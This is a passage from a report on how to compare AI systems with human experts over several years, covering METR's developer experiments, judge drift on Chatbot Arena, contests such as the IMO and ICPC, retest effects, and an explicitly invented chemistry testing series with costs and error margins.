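The approaches so far all need experts who stay comparable from one round of testing to the next, or at least a record of what such experts could once do. Suppose evaluators test 100 programmers without AI in 2024 and want to repeat the test in 2028. By then, most programmers may use AI for nearly everything they write. The evaluators can forbid it during the test, but they will be measuring people who are out of practice at working without it, and those who agree to take part may be unusual. If the evaluators allow AI, the human score will depend on how good the 2028 assistant is.

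These invented scores show how much the choice can matter:

| | 2024 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50% | 90% |
| Experts without AI | 70% | 66% |
| Experts with that year's AI | 75% | 92% |

AI goes from 20 points behind unaided experts to 24 points ahead of them, but only from 25 points behind aided experts to 2 points behind. It may never get far ahead of aided experts, because an expert who trusts the assistant can hand in its answer. The comparison with unaided experts describes fewer working experts each year. Comparing AI with aided experts is closer to real work, but those experts improve with every new model, so the comparison hides most of the progress in AI.

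"Expert without AI" remains a clear definition even if few people work that way, just as a teacher can still test long division though hardly anyone does it for a living. But evaluators also have to find people who fit the definition, persuade them to take part, and make sure they follow the rules.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR ran into this problem when it tried to measure whether AI makes programmers faster. In its first experiment, which used data from February to June 2025, it paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour and let them use AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed this. In February 2026, it published the results and explained why it considers them unreliable (METR, 2026).

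The second experiment had 57 developers, 10 from the first and 47 new ones. Their median experience was 10 years. Each developer chose tasks from their own open-source projects and described each one in advance. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for it, and the developer recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Effect of allowing AI on working time | Confidence interval |
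|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer (slower) | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter (faster) | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | 4% shorter (faster) | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so chance could explain either speedup. METR's main concern, though, is the developers and tasks missing from the data. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

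If developers withhold tasks where AI helps, the measured speedup will be too small. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps, it saves only about 7% of the time on the remaining seven. Because of this selection, METR thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up, but it says the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error.

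METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Based on interviews and surveys, it believes that developers refused to work without AI mainly because they expected more from it, and that the lower pay contributed. This is plausible, but some who refused at $50 an hour might have accepted at $150, and we can't tell from the data how many. The measure changed while it was being used to track change over time, as NAEP's reading test did in 1986.

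There were smaller problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long the original task had taken.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing data might matter. AI reduced working time by 6% in the whole sample, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and by 25% for the developer it helped most. If half of the developers and tasks were missing and had savings as large as these higher figures, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and does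 not offer 20% as a best guess. It is not a firm upper limit either, because AI could have saved more time on the missing tasks than on any in the data.

The tasks done without AI matter most for comparing AI with experts, because they provide a human baseline. The developers tended to withhold tasks on which people are slow compared with AI, so the remaining tasks understate the gap between unaided experts and AI.

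Even with complete data, the experiment could not show whether the tools had improved or the people had changed, because it compares working time with AI to working time without it. If developers have lost practice and now take 10% longer without AI, a 19% slowdown shrinks to 8% even though the tools are no better. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. To separate the two explanations, METR would need to know how long developers took without AI on the same tasks, or equally hard ones, in both years.

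METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to take part. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks they dislike. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, but it expects that more people would then refuse. Fixed tasks come closest to what a long series needs, although they would not bring back developers who refuse to work without AI.

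### Control groups that use AI anyway

People who agree to work without AI do not always do so. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 31% of the control group, who were not supposed to use AI, left the experiment's web page during the task. This alone is weak evidence of AI use, since 19% of those given an AI assistant also left. The researchers also found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the control group, and sudden jumps in text length for another 7%. They estimate that 13% of the group broke the rule (11% of the less educated participants and 15% of the more educated ones).

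If a growing share of experts secretly use AI, human ability could appear to improve, whereas a constant rate of cheating would distort comparisons over time only slightly. Suppose honest experts score 60% and cheaters score 90%. If 13% cheat in one wave, the group averages about 64%. If 30% cheat in the next, it averages 69%, although nobody has become more skilled. Better AI would increase the error by raising the cheaters' scores.

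*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such contamination is likely in online studies because AI tools are freely available. It recommends verifying that the control group did not use AI, and giving both groups the same interface with the AI features disabled for the control group. Supervised in-person testing would be safer, but busy specialists may not be willing to travel.

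### Baselines that move with the technology

Researchers who conduct human uplift studies face the same problems. These studies measure how much access to AI changes people's performance, usually by giving one randomly chosen group access but not another. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews held in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had experience of such studies. The interviewees' studies covered fields such as biology, cybersecurity and medicine, and had a median of 110 participants.

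The interviewees differed on what people without AI should be allowed to use. Some studies permit only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. "Without AI" therefore means little unless evaluators list the permitted tools. Even "internet search only" can change between waves, because search engines have added AI-written answers.

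Experts aided by AI are even harder to keep constant. Someone who has never used generative AI may gain little from it at first and much more after six months of practice, so the same person can get different results with the same model. The model may also change. One research team noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, though its name stayed the same, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If a model is updated during a study, some participants may have used a different system from others.

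Another interviewee said that if researchers retested the same group six months later, "the world has probably changed in pretty meaningful ways", since people would be more familiar with AI. Retesting a panel instead of drawing a fresh sample would not prevent this change.

Updating an old baseline can make a comparison more realistic, but it can also hide large changes. Paskov and colleagues report that one interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each year's model raises novices' success at a dangerous task by 6 points over the previous year's model. A regulator who worries only about increases of 10 points or more would never object, even though success would rise by 30 points in five years. Comparing every model with the first year's baseline would show the full increase, but not how much a new model adds to what people can already get elsewhere.

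The interviewees proposed standard sets of permitted tools for common settings, access to fixed model versions throughout a study, and tests of how well participants use AI. They also suggested giving the control group restricted laptops and letting people admit afterwards, without penalty, that they had used AI.

These reports describe difficulties but do not measure the resulting errors. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people. Most of those who agreed to be interviewed were in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company. But METR encountered several of the same problems in its second experiment, most of which took place after the interviews.

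### Judges who become stricter

People also serve as judges in comparisons, and there is much better evidence of drift in that role. In the Chatbot Arena study described earlier, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues tracked many voters by an identifier based on network address, which sometimes covers more than one person. Among identifiers active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30.

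Replacing the judges would not have stopped the drift. Chen and colleagues found that newcomers' first recorded votes were also harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make the next vote harsher, which suggests that standards rose slowly with experience. The votes cannot show whether people had come to demand better answers or had become better at noticing flaws.

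The ranking of the models was much steadier in 2024. Over seven months of that year, the 95% interval for the change in the stronger model's share of decisive votes was −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, however, that share had fallen by as much as 9 points during the first months, when there were few votes and few models. The evidence for stable rankings therefore comes mainly from 2024.

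Frozen reference models can remove most of the drift in "both are bad" votes. To correct one model's results, Chen and colleagues estimated how the share of these votes changed each month on pairs that did not include the model, then subtracted those changes from the results for the model's own pairs. Suppose the share for a model's pairs rises from 15% to 24% over five months, or 1.8 points a month. If the share for all other pairs rises by 8 points over the same period, 1 point is left to explain, or 0.2 points a month.

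This correction cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before it, seventeen of the eighteen frozen models with enough votes seemed to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend, so the correction works well on average but not perfectly for every model.

This method works because the same population of judges evaluates the reference models and the other models in the same month. A change in the judges' standards affects the scores of both, and evaluators can measure that change on the reference models.

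Evaluators can rerun a frozen AI model to check whether a test has changed, but they have no unchanging expert to check for changes on the human side. Suppose chemists' average score falls from 70% to 66% between two waves, while a frozen model scores 50% both times. The model's result suggests that the questions and scoring have not changed. But it can't show whether the chemists became less skilled, made less effort or came from a weaker group of volunteers. It also can't reveal a change in procedure that affects only people, such as a pay cut.

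The Arena study also provides no evidence that people's abilities changed, since someone can become a harsher judge of essays without becoming a better or worse writer. The study does not show that preferences between human and AI work stay stable either, because both answers in every pair came from AI. Judges who learn to recognise AI writing might start to favour or penalise it.

Chen and colleagues point out that not all drift is an error. If people's needs have grown, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that. They recommend publishing both a score against a fixed standard and a score against the current one.

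### Contests with new people and new tasks

Another response is to let both the people and the tasks change, as contests do. In each contest, a new group of people and the latest AI systems attempt the same previously unseen problems at about the same time. The organisers would recruit and motivate the people even without the AI comparison.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems each year for school students under 20. At the 2024 contest, a Google system solved four of them over two to three days and reached a silver-medal score. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025 but scored below the five students with full marks. In 2026, 7 of the 666 human contestants got full marks, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their systems did too.

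The comparison is not fully equal. The companies received the problems after the students had finished the exam, but had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu says that the rules prohibited human help and that the organisers graded the answers. In 2025, the organisers warned that they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved (AFP, 2025).

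The IMO also has a maximum score of 42, so an AI system can tie with students who get full marks but never beat them. An investor quoted by The Straits Times said that he had given the 2026 problems to four other leading AI models, and that all of them had scored 42. If so, later contests of similar difficulty will show little further progress in AI.

Conditions were closer to equal at the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams have five hours to solve twelve problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system received the problems in the same format as the teams, had the same time limit and used an official judge. It solved all twelve, while the best human team solved eleven. Google DeepMind (2025) says its system solved ten, which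 would have placed it second among the teams.

Even in a programming contest, it is unclear what counts as one contestant. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI's entry combined several models. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. A human team is three students sharing one computer.

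Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026. Out of hundreds of entrants, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Finishing first in such a large field takes some luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies in these contests, says that tournament results are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests, and that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The people in the Cup therefore do not provide a baseline for unaided experts.

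### What a contest cannot measure

A well-run contest can show who did better on that day's problems. To measure progress over several years, however, evaluators have to assume that the human field has stayed the same:

change in AI's lead = change in AI − change in the human field

The same contest results can reflect different amounts of AI progress, depending on how the human field has changed. Suppose an AI system beats 60% of the contestants one year and its successor beats 80% the next. If contestants' abilities are normally distributed, AI has gained about 0.6 standard deviations relative to the field. That is its actual gain only if the field's average ability has stayed the same. If the average has fallen by 0.3 standard deviations because the strongest people stopped entering, AI has gained only 0.3. If the average has risen by 0.3 because contestants started using AI, AI has gained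 0.9.

The assumption that the human field stays constant is more plausible for the IMO than for the Metaculus Cup. The IMO has an age limit, and countries choose their contestants through their own competitions, so the field may change little over a few years. But the number of perfect scores still rose from five in 2025 to seven in 2026, which could reflect easier problems, stronger students or chance.

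The Metaculus Cup's field depends much more on who decides to enter. Its human participants shared a prize of $5,000. According to Hindustan Times, the AI company FutureSearch had made more than that on a prediction market by the time of the contest, gaining about 6% on a $100,000 portfolio. If skilled human forecasters can also earn more elsewhere, some may stop entering, and AI would then rise in the rankings without improving.

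### Continuous evaluation

Contests take place too rarely for some purposes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends continuous evaluation instead of a search for one definitive benchmark. It calls for public and charitable funders to support organisations outside the leading AI companies in continually developing new tests, keeping sets of questions secret, and tracking how AI performs on real work. Its examples include tests with new questions every month and tests that generate questions while the AI system takes them.

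The report argues that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that even annual assessments would be too slow if AI changes the world in the late 2020s. (It discloses that language models did most of the drafting, while its human authors directed, checked and revised the text.) The argument is strong for a government that needs to know what current systems can do. For example, a government deciding whether to restrict a dangerous capability does not need to compare this year's score with one from 2021.

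The approaches that Sarma and colleagues list replace the questions but not the human baseline, which is much harder to update. Evaluators can run a new model on an existing test in a day or two, but one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that testing another model in an uplift study means recruiting new participants. A test with new questions every month would need new human results every month, or a way to link the new questions to old ones.

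FutureEval, which Metaculus launched in February 2026, shows that people can be part of continuous evaluation. It compares AI systems with the platform's community and selected professional forecasters as new questions appear. At launch, Metaculus (2026) said people were still ahead and projected that AI could pass the community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. The gap between bots and professionals had almost closed by summer 2026.

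Metaculus says FutureEval avoids saturation because the questions can keep getting harder. The comparison with people stays informative because they face the harder questions too, but an AI system's own score can stay the same while the system improves. The gap between AI systems and the professionals can shrink because the professionals get worse, or persist because they make better use of AI. Forecasting suits this format unusually well because new events provide both questions and answers. In chemistry, experts would have to write new questions, check them and find other experts to attempt them.

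### Can saved human work replace new experts?

Experts' saved work stays the same even as the experts change. In 2030, judges could grade a chemist's answer from 2024 alongside answers from new AI systems, even if chemists by then rarely work without AI. If the judges didn't know which answers were which, a stricter standard would affect both the human and AI answers.

Chen and colleagues similarly suggest using saved pairs of prompts and answers as a reference for Chatbot Arena. These would be a stricter reference than frozen models, which still receive new prompts. Saved professional work, such as the reports and other documents collected for GDPval, could serve the same purpose when comparing people with AI.

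An archive of earlier human results is a good answer to much of the case against a constant human side. If evaluators had already tested enough programmers, they would not have to find ones in 2030 who are willing and able to work without AI. Later increases in cheating, cuts in pay and changes in who volunteers would not affect the archived results.

But saved work is useful only for the tasks that people did. Once AI systems get nearly all of those tasks right, researchers can use the archive to confirm that the systems have passed the experts of 2024, but not to measure by how much. The archive contains no answers to harder tasks written later. If the old tasks or the experts' answers enter the training data, AI scores on those tasks will also stop being reliable.

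The records evaluators kept also matter. Evaluators need people's full answers to repair a faulty test or regrade the work by a new standard. They cannot compare speed later without recorded working times, or check what "unaided" meant without a log of the tools people used.

Some work also becomes dated. A program from 2024 may rely on software that nobody uses in 2030, and a medical recommendation may follow guidelines that have since changed. A judge may mark such work down for being out of date, or recognise it as old and guess that a person wrote it. Evaluators can ask judges to apply the standards of 2024, but the judges may find it hard to ignore what they have learned since. This problem is smaller for mathematics, where a correct proof remains correct.

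The archive also covers only the people and conditions recorded in it. If an AI system produces better work in 2030 than chemists working alone did in 2024, it has surpassed those chemists on those tasks. Comparing it with the chemists of 2030, who may have lost some skills and gained powerful assistants, requires testing people in 2030.

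## What a fixed frame would need to provide

To measure progress over several waves, evaluators have to keep the people, tasks, conditions, scoring and AI system constant, or measure how much each of them changed. That leads to nine requirements:

| What can change | Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| People | A written definition of the expert population and one recruitment rule for every wave | Weaker recruits make AI seem to improve |
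| People | Separate results for experts with and without AI | Better assistants make the experts themselves seem more skilled |
| Tasks | Sealed anchor items, from easy ones to ones beyond current experts | Saturation hides progress, or memorised answers imitate it |
| Tasks | A custodian who does not build AI systems | Developers learn the items or influence which ones stay |
| Conditions | Equal time, tools and incentives | A handicap on one side looks like a lack of ability |
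| Conditions | An overlap study whenever anything changes | A new procedure looks like a change in ability |
| Scoring | Saved human answers, which judges grade again in every wave | Stricter judges make people or AI seem worse |
| AI system | A stated harness, and frozen reference models re-run in every wave | A change in the testing looks like a change in AI |
| All of these | Published uncertainty that includes link error | Chance looks like a trend |

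### Rules that a second team could follow

A fixed frame needs a recruitment rule that someone else can apply years later. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, recruited people through the researchers' professional networks. The recruits made 733 attempts, but the number of people is uncertain because the two sets of records had no common identifier. This is good enough for timing tasks once, but another team running a second wave would have different contacts and could not tell who had taken part before.

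The choice of tasks needs a written rule too. After METR's new task suite changed the trend in time horizons, METR concluded that it is important to define the range of tasks a measurement should cover. Such a rule might fix the share of tasks from each branch of chemistry and the share that require reading a graph.

Equal conditions mean that people take the same version of the test as AI. *CogArena* (2026), a test of AI agents on psychology experiments, instead takes its human baselines from earlier studies. It removed deadlines for the agents. In one task, its images are probably easier than the original photographs, and *CogArena* expects that people taking this version would beat the baseline. It advises against reading its scores as a comparison with people tested on its own platform.

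When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, it did an overlap study, much like NAEP's bridge studies, by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. With the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with either version. METR therefore thinks the software explains little of the change in its results.

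Even with separate results, experts with AI could score higher because the experts improved or because the assistant did. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) argues that any claim about a change in human ability needs regular tests without AI or with a fixed model. A series could therefore include a third group that uses the same archived assistant in every wave.

For work that judges have to rate, Chen and colleagues suggest asking which answer in each pair is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. Votes on Chatbot Arena mix the two questions.

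Their study also shows how easily researchers can understate uncertainty. The standard error of their main trend was 0.18 percentage points a month when they allowed for events that affect all votes in the same week, such as a temporary change to the website, but would have been 0.07 if they hadn't. This problem is worse in a series with a wave every two years, because anything unusual about a wave affects everyone in it, and three waves are too few to show how large such effects usually are. Spreading each wave over several dates and places would help.

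### New experts or the same ones again

Suppose experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and evaluators test 20 new experts in each wave. Even if the profession has not changed, the averages of two such panels will differ by up to about 9 points in 95% of cases:

1.96 × 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 9.3

If evaluators instead retest the same 20 people, and their scores in the two waves correlate at 0.8, the margin is about 4 points:

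1.96 × 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8) / 20) ≈ 4.2

But people who return are older, have more experience and know the test. *Polygenic scores for executive functioning as predictors of performance improvements* cites a meta-analysis of 122 studies of repeated cognitive tests. Scores were 0.3 standard deviations higher on the second test and 0.5 higher on the third, then levelled off. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, those gains are 4.5 points in the second wave and 7.5 in the third. Practice could therefore add more error than retesting the same people removes, and a larger panel would not reduce that error.

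Giving returning experts new tasks should reduce practice effects. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake an identical test, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate version. Most of this reduction disappears if the alternate questions differ only on the surface, so changing the numbers in a chemistry problem isn't enough.

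Waiting longer between waves is less reliable. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* cites evidence that practice effects can last up to seven years, but it also cites a study with frequent tests in which the effects shrank after about three months.

Most of this evidence comes from general cognitive tests, and retaking a test of professional knowledge may have a different effect. *Practice effects in medical school entrance testing* found that applicants gained about 0.4 standard deviations the first time they retook an admission test. But applicants have a strong reason to study between attempts, so some of that gain may be learning. In *Repeat testing effects on credentialing exams* (2015), people who retook the identical exam gained no more than people who took a parallel one. On questions they had got wrong the first time, those who retook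 the identical exam chose the same wrong option 68% of the time. So professionals may gain little from having seen a question before, if nobody tells them the answer.

Subtracting the gap between returning experts and newcomers corrects for practice but loses the precision gained by retesting the same people. If returning experts average 73% and newcomers 69% in the same wave, subtracting the 4-point gap from the returning experts' average just gives the newcomers' average. With 20 people in each group, the margin goes back to 9 points. Testing more new people is more useful. Two fresh samples of 100 give the same 4-point margin as retesting 20 people, without the practice effect.

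Retesting also requires many tasks per person. Someone with a 70% chance of success on each of 50 tasks will score within about 6.5 points of 70% two thirds of the time. If the total spread among experts is 15 points, chance limits the correlation between waves to about 0.81, even if nobody's ability changes. With only 10 tasks each, chance would account for nearly all of the spread, and the correlation would be close to zero. Panels therefore suit short tasks much better than tasks that take hours.

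### The five approaches against the requirements

The table shows how far each approach, as used so far, meets the requirements. The surveys column describes school surveys such as NAEP and PISA.

| Requirement | Repeated surveys | Statistical linking | Time horizons | Demand ratings | Replacing people and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined population | Yes | No, reuses published scores | In part, hired professionals | In part, mostly pupils and volunteers | Varies, many entrants select themselves |
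| Sealed anchors | Yes | No, shared models link the tests | In part, some tasks are public | No, written levels replace them | Rarely, most tasks are new |
| Equal conditions | Yes, among people | No, sources differ | In part, pay and time limits affected people | No, people and AI took different tests | Nearly, in the best contests |
| Overlap studies | Yes | Built in, but usually only for AI | For AI only | Not yet, for new raters | Rarely |
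| Saved answers and frozen models | Not for AI | Old scores only | Some old models re-run | No | Rarely |
| Uncertainty with link error | Yes | In part | In part | Not yet | Rarely |
| Independent custody | Yes | No | In part | No, uses existing benchmarks | Yes, in major contests |

None of the five approaches seems to have reported separate results over time for experts with and without AI. Surveys meet the most requirements, but they have had decades of public funding and test children instead of experts. The approaches can also be combined. For example, a survey could supply the human results, and statistical linking could place new AI systems on the scale between survey waves.

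Some of the disagreements exist only because researchers want to measure different things. Burnell and colleagues, for example, chose a representative sample of adults because they want to measure general intelligence. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on what to measure.

One question is whether an outside description of a task can stand in for its difficulty for AI. METR uses the time humans take to do the task, and Zhou and colleagues use written levels. Nguyen and Fithian warn that any such feature can give the scale a meaning only if it predicts difficulty for AI, which researchers can check with data.

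Another question is whether a test should stay the same. NAEP's tradition is to keep it the same. Sarma and colleagues prefer tests that keep changing, and consider many imperfect signals more useful than one definitive measure. Evaluators can do both by mixing old anchors with new tasks. But expert time is limited, and anyone who wants to know when AI passed experts should use it on the anchors first.

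Researchers also disagree about what counts as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole product, while ARC Prize prefers to test every model in the same harness. The whole product is more comparable to a working expert, who also uses tools, but it changes in more ways between rounds of testing.

### An illustrative series in chemistry

Everything in this example is invented. The population is chemists with a PhD and at least three years of laboratory work since earning it. In 2027, 2029 and 2031, the organisers invite people chosen at random from the membership lists of professional societies and publish the share who accept. Participants earn $150 an hour plus a bonus for correct answers, and work in supervised rooms.

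The test has 150 tasks of about ten minutes each, such as interpreting a spectrum or finding the flaw in a procedure. The organisers divide them into three sets of 50 with a similar mix of difficulty and give each new chemist one set at random. Returning chemists get a set they have not seen before.

In each wave, new AI systems receive only one unused set, plus the sets that developers have already received. The organisers also store a frozen open-weight model and run it on all three sets in every wave, using computers without an internet connection so that these runs don't reveal the tasks to any developer. The results show whether the sets are equally hard for at least one AI system.

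| Result | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new chemists without AI | 70% | 69% | 65% |
| 20 returning chemists without AI | – | 72% | 69% |
| 50 new chemists with that year's AI | 76% | 86% | 89% |
| Best AI system, unused tasks | 58% | 74% | 86% |
| Best AI system, tasks sent in earlier waves | – | 79% | 90% |
| Frozen model | 45% | 45% | 41% |
| Chemists' answers from 2027, graded again | 70% | 70% | 66% |

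Suppose unaided chemists lead by 12 points in 2027 and AI leads by 5 in 2029, with standard errors of 1.5 points for the chemists and 3 for the AI. The AI's standard error includes link error because each wave uses a different set of test items. The 95% margin of error on AI's lead is 1.96 × √(1.5² + 3²), or about 7 points, so the 2029 result alone does not show that AI is ahead. If the gap changed at a steady rate, AI passed the chemists about 17 months after the first wave, give or take 7 months.

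In 2031, the chemists' score drops by 4 points. The scores of the frozen model and the regraded 2027 answers drop by the same amount, so the judges have probably become stricter while the chemists have stayed the same. Someone still using the chemists' 2027 score of 70% would report a 16-point AI lead in 2031, but the lead was 21 points when the same judges graded both that year.

AI scores 5 points higher in 2029 and 4 points higher in 2031 on tasks that developers received in earlier waves than on unused tasks. Chance could explain either difference, but both are in the direction leakage would cause, so the main result should come from the unused tasks. The returning chemists score 3 or 4 points higher than the new ones. That is about what one would expect from practice, even on new tasks, but with only 20 people it could also be chance.

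In 2031, the chemists with AI score 3 points higher than the best system alone, well within the margin of error. AI is clearly ahead of unaided chemists by then, but it might not be ahead of chemists who use it.

The three waves involve 490 test sessions of ten hours each, including instructions and breaks. That is 4,900 hours, nearly twice as many as in the original study by Kwa and colleagues. Paying the chemists $150 an hour costs $735,000 before bonuses. If writing and checking each task takes eight hours at the same rate, the 150 tasks add $180,000. The total is about $0.9 million, not counting staff, rooms, judging or AI use. Paying $50 an hour would save almost $500,000 on the test sessions, but METR's experience suggests that it could also drive away experts who dislike working without AI.

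If each task took four hours instead of ten minutes, the same number of attempts would cost about $15 million. A series with long tasks would therefore have to use far fewer attempts, which would widen its margins of error.

### When AI passes every expert

If an AI system scores higher than every chemist in the sample by 2033, its percentile can no longer rise. A system that barely beats the best chemist gets the same percentile as one that is far better.

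Whether a system is "better than every expert" also depends on how many experts took part. If ability is normally distributed, the best of 20 people is typically 1.9 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability, Burnell and colleagues advise further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from a system at the 99th percentile on all ten of their faculties.

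Harder tasks alone cannot extend the human scale. If none of 100 chemists solves a task, their true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. The task is therefore at least 3.5 logits harder than one they solve half the time, but it could be 5 or 10 logits harder, so evaluators could report only a minimum for AI's lead.

Testing teams would raise the human level, which would extend the comparison somewhat. If each chemist has a 5% chance of solving a task, and their chances are independent, a team of five will include at least one who can solve it 23% of the time. That is an increase of 1.7 logits, or more than three years of progress for an AI that gains 0.5 logits a year. The increase would be smaller if the chemists tend to fail on the same problems, as the FrontierMath teams did. Testing teams also usefully measures whether AI can replace a group, but this comparison ends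 too once AI beats the teams.

Testing experts at several time limits shows how much human work an AI result is equivalent to. Suppose chemists solve 5% of the hardest tasks in ten minutes, 20% in a day and 50% in two weeks. An AI system that solves 50% matches two weeks of a chemist's work on those tasks. Unlike METR's time horizon, this comparison counts the chemists who fail. It stops working when people lack an idea or knowledge that more time would not supply. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed alongside accuracy, which would also distinguish between systems that all get the right answers.

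Harder tasks with no human score can still measure progress from one AI system to the next. The answers could come from unpublished experiments or, in mathematics, from proofs that software can check. If a new system solves 60% of such tasks and its predecessor solved 30%, it has improved by about 1.3 logits. But this improvement doesn't measure how far either system is above people. This method also requires someone to recognise a correct answer, which may be difficult in fields where experts judge quality by their own understanding.

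These extensions answer different questions, so evaluators should report each as a separate series instead of adding it to the old human scale. Evaluators should also keep the easy tasks, because a system that beats every chemist on hard problems may still make mistakes no chemist would make on simple ones. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of whether models answer 544 elementary questions correctly every time they are asked.

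### Who could run it

No organisation appears to have started or funded a series that meets these requirements by December 2026, but several have built parts of one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the most relevant programme for custody of test data. In July 2026, it launched a service that tests AI models on data that neither the public nor developers can see (NIST, 2026). Outside groups supply the datasets, and NIST acts as a neutral third party and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The service began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the first tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

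NIST's road map covers datasets and models but not tests of human experts. How well the service protects its data will also depend on whether the models run on NIST's computers or their developers'.

Other projects repeat their measurements without repeating the human baseline. Q16 PBC, a public benefit corporation, is recruiting volunteers for a quarterly assessment of AI (*Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment*), but its panel gives expert judgments about AI and does not take tests. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving argues in *Capability evaluations are not on track* that the urgent need is for more demanding tests of AI agents. The planned second round of superforecasters on ForecastBench and the professional teams at Metaculus come closer to a repeated human baseline, though only in forecasting.

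A new custodian could use existing testing methods. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026), by Tim Moses, is a current reference on building score scales and linking tests. NCME's *Testing Standards* describes the joint standards of three American professional bodies for educational and psychological tests, which have been free to read since 2021. These were written for tests of people, so a custodian would have to add rules for AI, such as who may send a task to a developer's computers and how long to keep an old model running.
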